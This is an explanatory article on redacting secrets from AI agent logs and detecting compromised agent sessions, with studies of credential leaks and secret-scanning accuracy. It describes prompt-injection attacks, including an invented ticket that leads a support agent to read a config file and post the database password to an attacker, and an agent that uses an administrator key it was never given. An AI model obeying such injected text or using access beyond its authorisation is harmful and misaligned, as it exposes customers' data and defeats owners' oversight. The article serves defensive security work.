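# Log redaction and anomaly detection for AI agents

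## What does an AI agent's log contain, and who can read it?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, calling tools, reading the results and choosing its next step. The software that runs the loop, called the harness, normally logs all of this. Engineers use the log to find faults and track costs. Security staff use it to detect when an agent has started acting for an attacker or gone beyond its task, so they would like to see everything in it. But the log can also contain passwords, access keys and customers' private details, and such secrets have leaked through logs before.

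Log redaction means removing or replacing the sensitive values in a log. Anomaly detection means comparing an agent's behaviour with what is normal for it and flagging the sessions that differ. The two conflict because a detector cannot use text that a redactor has removed. How much they conflict depends on what the log contained before redaction, which varies a good deal with settings that few people check.

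We use one invented example throughout. An online shop runs a customer-support agent that answers emailed complaints and questions, which the shop calls tickets. The agent has tools for listing tickets, reading a ticket, looking up a customer, drafting a reply and sending it. It also has a few tools it rarely needs, including one that reads the shop's configuration files and one that sends data to a web address.

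### From a tool call to a log entry

The model in an agent only produces text. The harness assembles a prompt from the owner's instructions, the descriptions of the available tools and the conversation so far, and sends it to the model. The model returns either an answer or a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments. If it returns a tool call, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and sends the updated prompt to the model. The loop ends when the model returns an answer with no tool call.

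Suppose the support agent needs to look up who wrote a ticket. The model outputs a call to `read_customer` with the customer number 4417. The harness checks that the agent may use this tool, queries the customer database and gets back a name, an email address, a postal address and a list of orders. It adds these to the conversation for the model to read and writes an entry in the log.

That entry is a span, a timed record of one operation, and the spans of a session nest inside one another to form a trace. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*, a walkthrough from an open-source project that defines common formats for such records, shows the usual structure, with one span for the whole agent run and, beneath it, one span for each model call and one for each tool call. A transcript, by contrast, is the full text of the session, including instructions, messages, tool arguments and tool results.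 A trace may contain all of that text or none of it.

The harness then sends the entry to a store, which keeps it and lets people search it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, documents the route for its Agent SDK, a kit for building agents on top of its coding agent, Claude Code. The harness gathers spans and events into batches, and a component called an exporter sends the batches out every five seconds by default, usually to a collector. OpenTelemetry's *Collector* describes the collector as a program that receives records, processes them and forwards them to one or more stores. On the way, it can retry failed deliveries, encrypt the data or filter out sensitive values.

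Records can be lost along this route. If the collector is unreachable, Claude Code by default drops the records without reporting an error to the application, and the agent keeps running. Killing the process also loses any records still waiting in the batch. The absence of log entries is therefore rather weak evidence that an agent did nothing.

Each system that receives the log also gives more people access to it. The engineers who maintain the support agent search the log store when a reply is wrong or slow. Security analysts read a copy in their Security Information and Event Management (SIEM) platform, which collects events from across a company. Anthropic suggests sending the SIEM each tool call and whether it was allowed, connections to outside tool servers, and changes in how much the agent may do without asking.

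Outside companies may also have access to the log, because many firms rent log storage from a vendor instead of running their own. What the vendor receives depends on how the firm connected its agent. Grafana Labs, which sells monitoring software, offers ready-made connections for popular coding agents that send only the model, token usage (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write), tool names and timing. Elsewhere in the same documentation, the company warns that it captures system prompts and messages unaltered, and advises customers with sensitive prompts to consider filtering them before export.

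### Metadata and content

The distinction between metadata and content separates Grafana's two cases. Metadata is the information a log records about an event other than its text, such as the tool's name, the time, the size of the result, the user and whether the call succeeded. Content is the text of prompts, replies, tool arguments and tool results.

For the customer lookup, the metadata might record that `read_customer` ran at 14:02:07, took 180 milliseconds, returned 2,310 bytes and succeeded. The content is the number 4417 and everything the database returned about that customer. A thief who stole the content would have the customer's home address, whereas the metadata would reveal only that the shop looked somebody up.

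Metadata can still identify people. When staff sign in to Claude Code through a company gateway, Anthropic attaches their email address to every exported record. But when an application serves many people from one account, each record identifies the application's credential rather than the customer. The shop would have to add the customer's identity itself to know whom the agent was acting for.

### What the OpenTelemetry conventions ask for

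If each maker's harness used different names for these fields, a detector built for one harness would be useless on another. OpenTelemetry's semantic conventions for generative AI are an attempt to standardize the names. They also grade how strongly a harness is expected to fill in each field. A required field must always be present, while an opt-in field is left empty unless someone asks for it. The grades in this table come from OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, and the middle column is not a complete list.

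| Span | Required | Recommended, or required when available | Opt-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model call | Operation name, provider | Model name, conversation identifier, token counts, reason the model stopped | Input messages, output messages, system instructions, tool definitions |
| Tool call | Operation name | Tool name, call identifier, tool description | Arguments, result |

For a tool call, the only field that a harness must always fill in records just that a tool ran. The field for the tool's name is only recommended. However, Greptime (2026), a database vendor that has tracked the releases, lists a rule in version 1.41 that the title of a tool-call span must include the name. The fields for the arguments and the result, `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` and `gen_ai.tool.call.result`, are opt-in.

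A tool's data can also appear in the input messages of a model call, which contain the conversation sent to the model, including earlier tool calls and their results. The convention's example shows a weather lookup, with its argument and answer, inside the message field. So if the shop left the tool fields empty but logged the messages, the customer's address would still reach the log with the next model call.

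OpenTelemetry does not record prompts and outputs by default because they are sensitive and often large, which raises storage costs and regulatory questions. A company may also want different rules for who sees operational data and who sees user data. For production systems where these concerns apply, OpenTelemetry recommends putting the content in a separate store with its own access controls and leaving only a reference on the span. A harness may offer a hook that lets the owner's code upload the content, and this hook should work whether or not the content fields are switched on. The text may therefore have been kept even if the trace contains none. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* also defines an opt-in event that stores inputs and outputs independently of the trace.

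These conventions are not final. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), a post on the blog of the vendor TrueFoundry, reports that version 1.42.0 of the main conventions moved the generative AI part to its own repository in June 2026. The post adds that the new repository was still labelled "Development" and had no official release as of 21 August. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* confirms the move, but not the dates. The grades in the table come from the text before the move. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, a list of fields updated since then, still includes both tool fields, with the same warning that they may contain sensitive information. The older text advised against recording tool definitions by default, while the newer one advises only against recording their optional parts.

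Detectors are harder to build when logs follow different versions of OpenTelemetry. Version 1.37 renamed the provider field from `gen_ai.system` to `gen_ai.provider.name`, but OpenTelemetry said existing software built on version 1.36 or earlier should not change its default output. A query for the new name will find nothing, without an error, in the records of a harness that still writes the old one.

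### What Claude Code records by default

Claude Code, a widely used harness, implements this as settings. The support agent is not a coding agent, but it would behave the same way if the shop had built it with the Agent SDK, because the SDK runs Claude Code underneath.

Claude Code exports nothing until an administrator or developer turns telemetry on and chooses an exporter. Traces need a further setting, since Anthropic still treats them as a beta feature. After that, the log fills with metadata. For each completed tool call Anthropic lists the tool name, success or failure, duration, the size in bytes of the input and of the result, and the source of the permission, such as a stored rule or a person who clicked yes. For each prompt there is a length but no text. Content needs separate switches:

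| Switch | What it adds |
|---|---|
| `OTEL_LOG_USER_PROMPTS` | The text of prompts |
| `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS` | Tool arguments, full commands, full error messages, and names that are otherwise masked |
| `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_CONTENT` | Tool content in traces, such as the text of a file or the output of a command |
| `OTEL_LOG_ASSISTANT_RESPONSES` | The text of the model's replies |
| `OTEL_LOG_RAW_API_BODIES` | Complete requests to the model and complete responses, with the model's extended thinking removed |

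If the switch for replies is not set, it follows the one for prompts, so a team that turns on prompt logging also logs the model's replies unless it explicitly turns reply logging off. Turning on the last switch makes most of the others redundant, because it logs complete requests, which contain the system prompt and the conversation, including tool results.

Masked tool names can hide differences between actions that matter for security. Suppose the shop connected its tools through MCP (Model Context Protocol), a common standard for connecting agents to external tools. Claude Code writes an event for each permission decision, and until someone turns on tool details, that event records every tool on a user-configured server as `mcp_tool`. Someone reading only that event couldn't distinguish looking up a customer from sending a file to a stranger.

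Even with every logging option turned on, the record is incomplete. Claude Code truncates individual tool arguments in its events at 512 characters and longer content at about 60 kilobytes, so an attacker's instructions at the end of a very long document could be missing from the log. It also records tool output only for calls that return successfully.

A code repository that a developer downloads can include its own configuration file for these settings, but Claude Code ignores anything in that file that would turn telemetry on, redirect it or capture content. A hostile repository therefore cannot use the file to steal the log. It can still turn an export off, unless the company's managed settings or the developer's own environment fix that value.

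### What counts as compromise

An agent is compromised when it acts for an attacker or does something its owner did not authorise. The best-known cause is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads and the agent follows them. To attack the support agent, someone would most obviously use a ticket, since anyone can write one. The attack is possible because the model receives the owner's instructions and the stranger's text in the same prompt and does not reliably keep them apart.

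An attacker may instead poison a tool. The model reads a description of what each tool does, so a false description can steer the agent before the tool runs. A poisoned tool can also return misleading results or do something other than what its description says. This is one reason it matters whether a log keeps tool definitions.

An attacker who steals a credential, such as a password or an access key, can give the agent orders while posing as a member of staff. They can also bypass the agent and use its key to access the customer database directly. The harness doesn't record this access, so only the database's own log would show it.

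Sometimes there is no attacker. The support agent, trying to settle a complaint about a refund, might find that it lacks permission, come across an administrator's key in a configuration file and use it without being told to. The shop would still want to know, and the log may look much the same as it would after an attack.

### Three sessions at the shop

In a normal session the support agent calls `list_tickets`, `read_ticket`, `read_customer`, `draft_reply` and `send_reply`, in that order.

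In session A, a ticket about a late parcel contains hidden instructions. The agent calls `list_tickets`, `read_ticket`, `read_customer`, `read_config`, `http_post` and `send_reply`. The call to `read_config` returns the shop's database address, which includes the password, as such addresses often do. The call to `http_post` sends this address to the attacker. The customer gets a reply and notices nothing wrong.

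In session B the agent makes the five normal calls in the normal order. But the reply, which contains a customer's details, goes to an outsider.

Session A stands out from its tool names alone because it makes two calls that support work hardly ever needs and replies without drafting first. Session B does not stand out, because its only problem is the recipient's address, which is an argument of `send_reply` and so counts as content. Neither OpenTelemetry nor Claude Code would log that address on default settings, so relying on metadata alone weakens detection. But if the shop turns on content logging to catch session B, the log will also contain a working database password from session A.

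### Four measures of a detector

Researchers judge detectors by a few numbers. Suppose a detector gives each of six sessions a suspicion score from 0 to 10. Session A gets a 9, session B gets a 3, and the other four, which are harmless, get 1, 2, 4 and 5.

Someone has to choose the score at which the detector flags a session. At a threshold of 6, it flags only A, one of the two attacks, so recall, the share of attacks flagged, is 50%. The false positive rate, the share of harmless sessions flagged, is zero. Precision, the share of flags that are real attacks, is 100%. At a threshold of 3, the detector flags A, B and two harmless sessions, so recall rises to 100%, the false positive rate rises to 50% and precision falls to 50%.

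AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", measures a detector's performance without requiring a choice of threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a random attacked session above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. Here, the two attacked sessions, A and B, and the four harmless ones form eight pairs. A scores higher than all four harmless sessions and B scores higher than two, so the detector ranks six of the eight pairs correctly, an AUROC of 0.75. That is the average of 1 for A and 0.5 for B, so the detector does no better than guessing on B.

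## How do secrets get into agent logs, and what has happened to them there?

In session A, the support agent called `read_config` and got back the shop's database password. If the shop logs all content, that one call puts eight copies of the password in the log. Three are easy to predict: the result of `read_config`, the arguments of `http_post`, which carried the password to the attacker, and the model output containing those arguments. The other five are in the inputs of the three model calls after `read_config`, since each input includes the conversation so far. The last two inputs each contain the password twice, in the earlier result and in the earlier arguments.

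A secret is a value that grants access to whoever holds it. Examples include passwords, the API keys that programs use to identify themselves to a service, and the session tokens that keep a user signed in. Agents need secrets for much of their work, and most of the ways secrets get into their logs involve no attacker.

### Arguments, files and process listings

Secrets get into logs most directly through tool arguments. Suppose the shop gave its agent a tool that runs terminal commands, and the agent used it to query the order database. If the database runs on PostgreSQL, the agent might sign in by starting the command with `PGPASSWORD=` followed by the password. Any log that records tool arguments would then contain the password, even if the query failed.

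Secrets also arrive in tool results, often because the agent reads more than it needs. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes a case from NordLayer, which sells security products, including the monitoring tool that observed the agent. An engineer asked a coding assistant to review some software changes. The project's instructions directed the assistant to a configuration file to get one access token for GitLab, a code storage service. The file also contained production passwords, a token for the human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service. In ten sessions over three weeks, the assistant read the entire file and sent its contents to an outside AI service.

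When the assistant then opened a fresh copy of the project that lacked the file, it retrieved all the computer's environment variables instead. These are named settings that the operating system passes to programs, and developers often keep keys in them, so this exposed more passwords. The assistant wrote that it had leaked secrets into the session's tool output and recommended replacing them. The account comes from a vendor and does not name the company, so it is better evidence of how such leaks happen than of how common they are.

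A process listing can expose secrets that have nothing to do with the agent's task. When someone starts a program from the command line, the operating system keeps the text of the command, including any password in it, and other programs can often read that text. An agent investigating a slow server might list the running programs and see a password that someone passed to a backup script as an argument. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found 110 instances of agent software passing credentials in command-line arguments or similarly exposed places, such as web addresses.

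### Debug output returned to the model

Chen and colleagues studied skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts that a user installs to give an agent a new ability. They sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills in a 12 February 2026 snapshot of SkillsMP, a public marketplace. They searched the instructions and code for terms related to credentials, then kept the 3,156 skills that appeared to do something risky with a credential, such as passing it to a logging function.

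The researchers ran each candidate skill with Claude Code in an isolated container holding fake credentials, each with a marker unique to the skill. They tested every skill three times on its advertised task and three times with material that contained an attacker's instructions, such as an order to output the API key. They kept skills that leaked credentials in at least two of the ordinary runs or at least one of the attacked ones. Three of the researchers then reviewed all 1,427 remaining skills by hand, because a skill that sends a key to the key's own service is working as intended.

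They confirmed 1,708 issues in 520 skills, or 3.1% of the sample. They judged 83 of these skills malicious and 437 careless. Debug logging accounted for 1,007 of the 1,371 issues in the careless skills, which is the study's headline figure of 73.5%. Those 1,007 issues are 59% of all the issues found.

Debug logging commonly exposes secrets because developers print values to check that their code works, and running that code through an agent sends the printed text to more places. When a developer runs a script, the text it prints to standard output appears on their screen and usually goes no further. When an agent runs the same script, the harness captures the text and adds it to the conversation as the tool's result. Any secret in that text then reaches the company running the model, any log that includes messages, and anyone who can persuade the agent to repeat it.

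One skill for Google Workspace, for example, printed the user's access token and refresh token after sign-in. Chen and colleagues confirmed in their sandbox that an attacker could extract both tokens by prompt injection. The attacker needed no flaw in the code beyond the print statement, since asking the agent to show the tokens in its output could be enough.

The 3.1% figure could well be too low, because the code analysis did not follow secrets that a script copied from one variable to another, and the researchers excluded skills that contained none of their search terms. The sample also comes from a single marketplace. However, the study counts a leak whenever a credential reached somewhere it did not belong, whether or not anyone stole it.

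In Chen and colleagues' sandbox tests, 283 of the 520 skills leaked credentials consistently without an attacker, meaning in at least two of three ordinary runs. The other 237 leaked in at most one ordinary run and qualified only because they leaked under attack. Chen and colleagues nevertheless describe 466 of the 520 as leaking credentials during normal execution.

### Approved commands saved to disk

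A secret can also end up in a file that few people think of as a log. Claude Code asks for permission before it runs a new terminal command. Lakera, an AI security company, has documented that if the developer chooses not to be asked again, Claude Code writes the exact command, including any password in it, to `.claude/settings.local.json` in the project's folder. Redacting the agent's telemetry would not remove the password from this file, because the file never passes through the collector.

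Apiiro, which sells application security products, searched the code-sharing site GitHub for these files. It found 104,185 public copies in 103,617 repositories (project folders with their history), according to Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub*. It counted 2,539 secrets in 1,994 of the repositories, or about one in 50. The secrets included an administrator's cloud key at a database vendor and the owner password of a medical-records database. Most of the repositories belonged to individuals, but Apiiro also identified 63 affected organisations.

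Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, replied that when Claude creates the file, the program automatically sets Git, the software that tracks a project's changes, to ignore it. He concluded that people had created and published these files manually. According to Apiiro, the protection is a setting on one developer's computer, so it is not copied with the project to another machine. It also has no effect on a file that someone has already committed (saved to the project's history).

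Apiiro also found that Claude had co-authored the commit that changed the file in 539 of 1,105 repositories with real secrets. That casts some doubt on the idea that people did this by hand, but it does not show who decided to include the file. Cybernews does not explain why this count uses 1,105 repositories rather than 1,994.

Lakera found the same settings file in 428 of about 46,500 packages it monitored on npm, a public library of JavaScript code. The bdtechtalks article *The silent threat of Claude Code (and other AI coding assistants)* reports that 33 of the files, or about one in 13, contained live credentials. This rate is higher than Apiiro's, but the two firms searched different places and may have counted different things as secrets.

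Secrets also end up in other files around an agent. Apiiro found them in chat transcripts, agents' memory files and handover notes that developers had committed to GitHub. GitGuardian, which sells secret-scanning software, found 24,008 different secrets in configuration files for MCP, according to Help Net Security's *29 million leaked secrets in 2025*. All three firms profit from concern about leaks, but they counted secrets in public files, so others can in principle repeat the counts. Ordinary scanners miss many of the secrets in saved commands because a password there can look like any other word.

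### Planting fake credentials in two million prompts

Everything in an agent's conversation also goes to the company that runs the model. That company may keep its own log, which the shop can neither search nor redact. Several companies may receive the same conversation, because many developers buy access through a router such as OpenRouter. A router offers one connection to many models and forwards each request to a provider that hosts the chosen model. Some providers pass requests on to other providers.

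From July to November 2026, a team led by HD Moore at the cybersecurity firm Dragos tested what happens to prompts along the way. They sent nearly two million prompts, each containing fake secrets that nobody had a legitimate reason to use. Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap* lists a one-time web address, a fake login and a working key to an empty account at AWS, Amazon's cloud service. Moore sent each secret in a single request to a single provider, according to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, so if anyone later used one, he knew which prompt they had seen and which route it had taken.

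The team found signs that attackers had broken into at least three hosting providers. In the worst case, the attackers stole about 200 AWS keys in the second half of October and tried some of them within hours. They looked for stored files, searched Amazon's secret-storage services for more secrets, tried to activate AI models at the account owner's expense, and added users to keep their access. In total, they made tens of thousands of requests with the stolen keys. Under30CEO reports that all three providers were unaware of the thefts until Dragos told them.

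Dragos also found leaks that required no break-in. Some resellers could read and keep customers' prompts using ordinary logging features. Moore sent identical requests for the same model through different resellers and could see which routes led to someone using the planted credentials. He concluded that certain intermediaries had logged prompts and passed them to people who used the credentials.

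UA.News reports that, from July through October, a Chinese AI laboratory's systems opened the planted web addresses from more than half of the requests sent to its models. The share was about two-thirds for requests marked as barring data collection or as Zero Data Retention, an option under which a provider is not supposed to store prompts or replies. Some of these requests had gone to American hosting companies that resold the laboratory's models. Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* reports that, in another case, someone in China opened a link 24 days after the request that contained it, and several devices opened it afterwards.

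Each secret existed in only one request, so these results are strong evidence that particular prompts reached people or systems that should not have had them. They are weaker evidence about who broke a privacy promise. Moore told Cybernews, for *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*, that "a privacy flag only binds the first hop". If someone opens a link from a prompt weeks later, the link must have been stored somewhere, but the provider that made the promise may have forwarded the prompt to a company that never made one.

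The attackers had copied some requests that the provider rejected before any model ran, which suggested to Moore that they were copying traffic as it entered the provider's systems. A provider that kept its promise not to store prompts could still lose data this way.

The results also don't give a leak rate for AI providers in general. The thefts affected particular companies, some for short periods, and Techno-Science notes that the experiment does not show that every provider discloses conversations. The count of used secrets is a minimum, because a thief who copied a prompt but never tried the key would have left no sign. The attackers almost certainly copied real customers' requests too, because the providers were processing them alongside the planted ones.

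OpenRouter removed three providers after the findings. It also withdrew the Zero Data Retention label from 125 of its connections to models until they pass new tests, in some cases as a precaution. It said nobody had breached its own systems. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* identifies the three providers as Together AI, Phala and Novita. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* confirms that all three published disclosures, but says that neither OpenRouter nor Dragos named the companies removed.

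According to ENTER.CO, the disclosures describe three different failures. Novita had misconfigured its routing, so for more than five months some requests for MiniMax models went to MiniMax itself. Phala reported that an attacker had compromised a server that was processing requests. At Together AI, a coding agent exposed a credential for a GitHub repository, and an outsider used it to download stored samples of other people's prompts from June and July. Any of those prompts might have contained more credentials.

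### Searching stolen records for credentials

A large store of text can be valuable to a thief. In January 2025, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It contained more than a million log entries, including users' chats and API keys. DeepSeek closed the database after Wiz reported it. Wiz did not show that a criminal had read the log.

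In August 2025, criminals exploited a similar store. They obtained access tokens for Drift, a chat product from the software company Salesloft, and used them to copy data from hundreds of Drift customers' accounts on Salesforce, where companies keep customer records, including support cases. Google's threat intelligence team reported that the thieves searched the stolen data for AWS keys, passwords and access tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that lost the text of its support cases, searched the same data and found 104 of its own API tokens. It replaced them all, although it had seen no suspicious use of them.

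Those support cases are much like the tickets in our example. A customer who cannot sign in may well paste a password into a complaint, and the support agent will read it with `read_ticket`. The shop's log could therefore contain secrets that the shop did not issue and cannot cancel, so it could only tell the customer about them.

### Revoking a secret after exposure

The shop's database password appears in the log eight times, so deleting only the entry where the shop discovers it leaves other copies in place. The shop may also have sent copies to its SIEM platform and its log vendor. The model provider received the password too, as did the attacker in session A. Deleting every log entry that contains the password keeps later readers from finding it there, but doesn't stop anyone who already has it from using it.

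Public code has the same problem. Chen and colleagues found that after developers removed hard-coded credentials from their repositories, the credentials remained in more than 50 forks, which are independent copies made by other people. A secret removed from the current version of a project also remains in the project's history.

The shop therefore has to revoke the secret, so that the service that issued it no longer accepts it. The owner usually does this by rotating the secret, which means creating a replacement, giving it to the programs that need it and cancelling the old value. Changing a database password both replaces and revokes it. Every copy of the old secret then stops working, including copies that the shop does not know about.

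Revoking a leaked key quickly matters a good deal. In 2024 the security firm Permiso deliberately left an AWS key in a file on GitHub, and attackers began trying to use it within minutes, as SC Media's *‘LLM hijacking’ of cloud infrastructure uncovered by researchers* reports. A private log gives an owner more time than a public file, but some of the Dragos keys lasted only hours. Giving each agent its own key also makes quick revocation easier, because cancelling a shared key breaks every program that uses it.

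A leaked key can still do damage months later if nobody revokes it. In October 2026, attackers published a malicious version of LiteLLM, a program that many companies use to connect their software to several model providers. That version stole credentials, including the provider keys that some installations kept in a database. Tech Trenches' *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three* traces the attack partly to a master key that someone had committed to a public repository in May and that still worked five months later. An overly powerful GitHub token and a loosened release check also contributed, so revoking the key alone might not have prevented the attack.

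Revoking a stolen credential does not undo what the thief has already done with it. The attackers in the Dragos experiment added their own users to the AWS account, and cancelling the stolen key might not remove them. After changing the database password, the shop should check the database's own log, because no other log shows direct access. It should look for unfamiliar sign-ins since session A and for new accounts or permissions.

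The shop can replace its database password in a few minutes, but it has no equivalent remedy for personal data such as customer 4417's home address.

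## How does software find a secret in a log?

Suppose the database address that the support agent read in session A is `postgres://support:winter2026@db.shop.example:5432/orders`. It contains the user name `support`, then the password `winter2026`, then the location of the database. To redact the log, software has to pick out `winter2026`, but nothing in those ten characters marks them as a password.

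Developers use about six methods to find secrets in logs, and most products combine several. Researchers judge the results by precision and recall, as they do for attack detectors, but count secrets instead of attacked sessions.

### Field names

The simplest method checks a field's name and ignores its value, so it works as well for a weak password as for a strong one. Warlock.js' *Redact secrets*, the documentation for a set of AI programming tools, describes a function that replaces the value of any field whose name contains one of 15 fragments, such as `password`, `authorization`, `cookie` or `token`.

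Matching on field names fails when the name doesn't suggest a secret. If the shop's configuration file calls the field `database_url`, none of the 15 fragments match. It also fails when the secret is in the middle of a longer text, such as a terminal command in a field called `command`. For free text, Warlock.js has a separate function that looks for known key formats.

Matching on fragments also removes data that nobody needs to hide. The fragment `token` matches `input_tokens`, which is only a count of the pieces of text sent to a model. The fragment `session` matches `session_id`, which an analyst needs in order to collect the records of one session.

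### Vendor patterns

Many companies issue keys in a recognisable format. AWS access key identifiers start with `AKIA`, and some GitHub tokens start with `ghp_`. A scanner can look for these with a regular expression, or regex, a pattern that describes a set of strings, such as "`AKIA` followed by 16 capital letters or digits".

Some values also contain a checksum, a digit or two calculated from the rest. The small library traceredact, which redacts agent logs, uses the checksum in payment card numbers to distinguish them from other long numbers. Only one in ten random strings of digits passes this check.

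A pattern finds only the kinds of secret it was written to match. *NovaFabric* (2026), a September paper on software that records agent runs, describes a test in which a planted token matched none of the 14 key formats the scanner recognised, so the scanner could not have caught it. The paper withdraws an earlier recall figure of 100% because the scenarios behind it never tested redaction. An October paper on the same recorder, also titled *NovaFabric* (2026), lists secrets the scanner misses, including passwords, private keys and connection strings, which are addresses like the shop's.

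A regex can miss a key even in a format it supports, because it often depends on the characters next to the key. Mishra (2026), in *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, generated keys from a scanner's own rules and placed them in ordinary surroundings, such as a settings file, a list or a web address. Version 8.21.2 of Gitleaks, a widely used free scanner, missed six of the nine key types it otherwise detected when a comma, a closing bracket or an ampersand came straight after the key. Its rules for those six types list the characters that may follow a key, and these three were not included. It found an AWS key in `cfg = "AKIA..."` but not in `f(AKIA...)`. It would also miss a key in the middle of a web address, where an ampersand usually separates one value from the next.

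Another scanner, written by Mishra, missed every key for the email service SendGrid that ended in a hyphen, or about one in 64 SendGrid keys. Both scanners had passed their projects' tests because the test examples always put the key in the same kind of place.

### A list of the organisation's own secrets

The shop already knows its database password, so it can search the log for that exact value. This finds `winter2026` wherever it appears, even without a label, a prefix or random-looking characters. It would find all eight copies from session A, unless the agent had changed the password's form.

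However, the redactor misses any secret that isn't on the list, such as a password that a customer pasted into a ticket. The list also has to be updated with session tokens that other services issue while the agent is working. It is a valuable target for attackers because it holds every secret in one place. And if a password is an ordinary word, such as `orders`, the redactor will also remove that word from customers' complaints about their orders.

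Exact matching also fails when the same value appears in another form. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where the Evidence Lives*, tested this with customer identifiers rather than passwords. They built simulated workflows that processed several customers' records, then replaced every identifier that was on a known list. Some notifications contained the identifiers in encoded form, and a matching program could still identify the right customer in 161 of 240 runs.

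A scanner without a list can sometimes check whether a key is live by trying it. TruffleHog, another popular scanner, can send a suspected AWS key to AWS to look up its owner. *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (Basak et al., 2023) found that this check raised TruffleHog's precision from 6% to 90% and cut its findings from about 91,000 to 611. The check is a good way to decide which keys to revoke first, but it is less suitable for redaction, because TruffleHog does not report a live key if the issuer's service is unreachable, and the key would then stay in the log.

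### Randomness

Computers generate most keys at random, and software can measure how random a string looks. The usual measure is Shannon entropy, in bits per character:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is a character's share of the string, and the sum runs over the distinct characters. In `winter2026`, eight characters appear once, so each has p = 0.1 and adds 0.1 × log₂ 10, or 0.332 bits. The digit 2 appears twice, so it has p = 0.2 and adds 0.2 × log₂ 5, or 0.464 bits. The total is 8 × 0.332 + 0.464, or about 3.1 bits.

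The example policy file for traceredact sets an entropy threshold of 4.0 bits per character and a minimum length of 20 characters, so `winter2026` meets neither requirement. A stronger password of the same length wouldn't either. Entropy is highest when every character is different, and the maximum for ten characters is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. A string needs at least 16 characters to reach 4.0.

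Hexadecimal keys have a similar problem because they use only 16 symbols, the digits 0 to 9 and the letters a to f, which limits their entropy to log₂ 16, or 4 bits. A random hexadecimal string of 40 characters typically scores about 3.7. Lowering the threshold to 3.5 would catch most such keys but also flag commit hashes, the 40-character hexadecimal labels that Git gives to saved changes. Commit hashes look as random as hexadecimal keys, so no threshold can separate the two.

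Basak and colleagues found many commit hashes among the false alarms they inspected. They also note that `ThisIsAReallyLongString` has an entropy of about 4.1 bits per character, roughly the same as a 47-character string that looks like a real key.

Entropy is more useful for checking what another method has found. *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (2026) describes a search for credentials that users had pasted into their prompts in 230,935 sessions with security-testing agents. The search matched 1,174 sessions. An entropy filter then discarded matches that looked like placeholders, leaving 1,059 sessions, or 0.46% of the total.

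### Surrounding words

People often say what a value is before they give it. *Secrets Redaction in Coding Agent Traces*, by LangWatch, a company that makes monitoring software for agents, describes a rule that looks for a value after a phrase such as "the admin password is". The rule redacts the value only if its entropy and mix of characters look like those of a real credential, so it leaves "the admin password is wrong" unchanged but could also miss a weak password.

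LangWatch combines this rule with patterns for keys from known vendors. To catch keys from other vendors, it also looks for a vendor-style prefix followed by a random-looking string.

### Language models

A language model can use all these clues together. OpenAI's Privacy Filter is a small model that labels each token in a text as harmless or as one of eight kinds of private data, including secrets. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on CredData, a collection of code containing labelled credentials. The model found 96.5% of the tokens that belonged to secrets, and 75% of what it flagged as secret was correct.

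The model did much worse on short invented examples. It found 71% of secrets when a phrase before the value identified it, 42% when the phrase came afterwards, and 36% when there was no phrase. It therefore has trouble with bare keys in tool output, which are common in agent logs.

In *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models*, Rahman, Wahab and colleagues (2025) used 761 regexes to collect possible secrets from code on GitHub, then asked a model to judge from the surrounding text whether each one was real. An 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that they had trained for the task recognised 1,463 of 1,500 real secrets and wrongly flagged 4 of 1,500 harmless strings.

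These figures don't count secrets that none of the 761 regexes matched, because those secrets never reached the model. Half of the test strings were real secrets, compared with about 15% of the full collection. A lower share of real secrets reduces precision, especially for less accurate models. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model given a few examples but no special training, had a precision of 93% on the test. With the same error rates on the full collection, its precision would be about 72%.

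### The database address in session A

The table shows how each method would handle the full address, and how it would handle the password if the agent later repeated it without the rest of the address.

| Method | Finds the full address? | Finds `winter2026` alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Field names | No, if the field is `database_url` | Only in a field with a name like `password` |
| Patterns for vendors' keys | No | No |
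| Pattern for addresses that contain a password | Yes | No |
| List of the shop's own secrets | Yes | Yes |
| Entropy, with a threshold of 4.0 | Only if the tool scores the whole address | No |
| Surrounding words | No, because no phrase introduces the password | Perhaps, after "the password is" |
| Language model | Probably | Uncertain |

The pattern for addresses works because the format is regular, with a user name, a colon, the password and an @ sign. Traceredact and LangWatch include such a pattern. Of 66 database and server addresses in Basak and colleagues' collection, the scanner TruffleHog found 98%, but Gitleaks, another scanner, found only 41%.

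The whole address scores about 4.5 bits of entropy, which is above the threshold, so the tool would flag it. But the address would still score about 4.2 without the user name and password, which is also above the threshold, so the flag wouldn't show that the address contains a secret.

The shop would do best to combine the address pattern with a list of its own secrets. The pattern catches addresses that nobody put on the list, and the list catches the password after the agent has taken it out of the address.

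### Measured accuracy

Basak and colleagues ran nine scanners on 818 GitHub repositories containing 15,084 known instances of secrets. The results are three years old but still useful because the researchers measured recall in two ways. One counts a secret as found if the scanner reports it at least once in a repository, while the other requires the scanner to report every place it occurs.

| Scanner | Precision | Secrets found at least once | Occurrences found |
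|---|---|---|---|
| Gitleaks | 46% | 88% | 86% |
| TruffleHog | 6% | 52% | 31% |
| GitHub's secret scanner | 75% | 36% | 3% |
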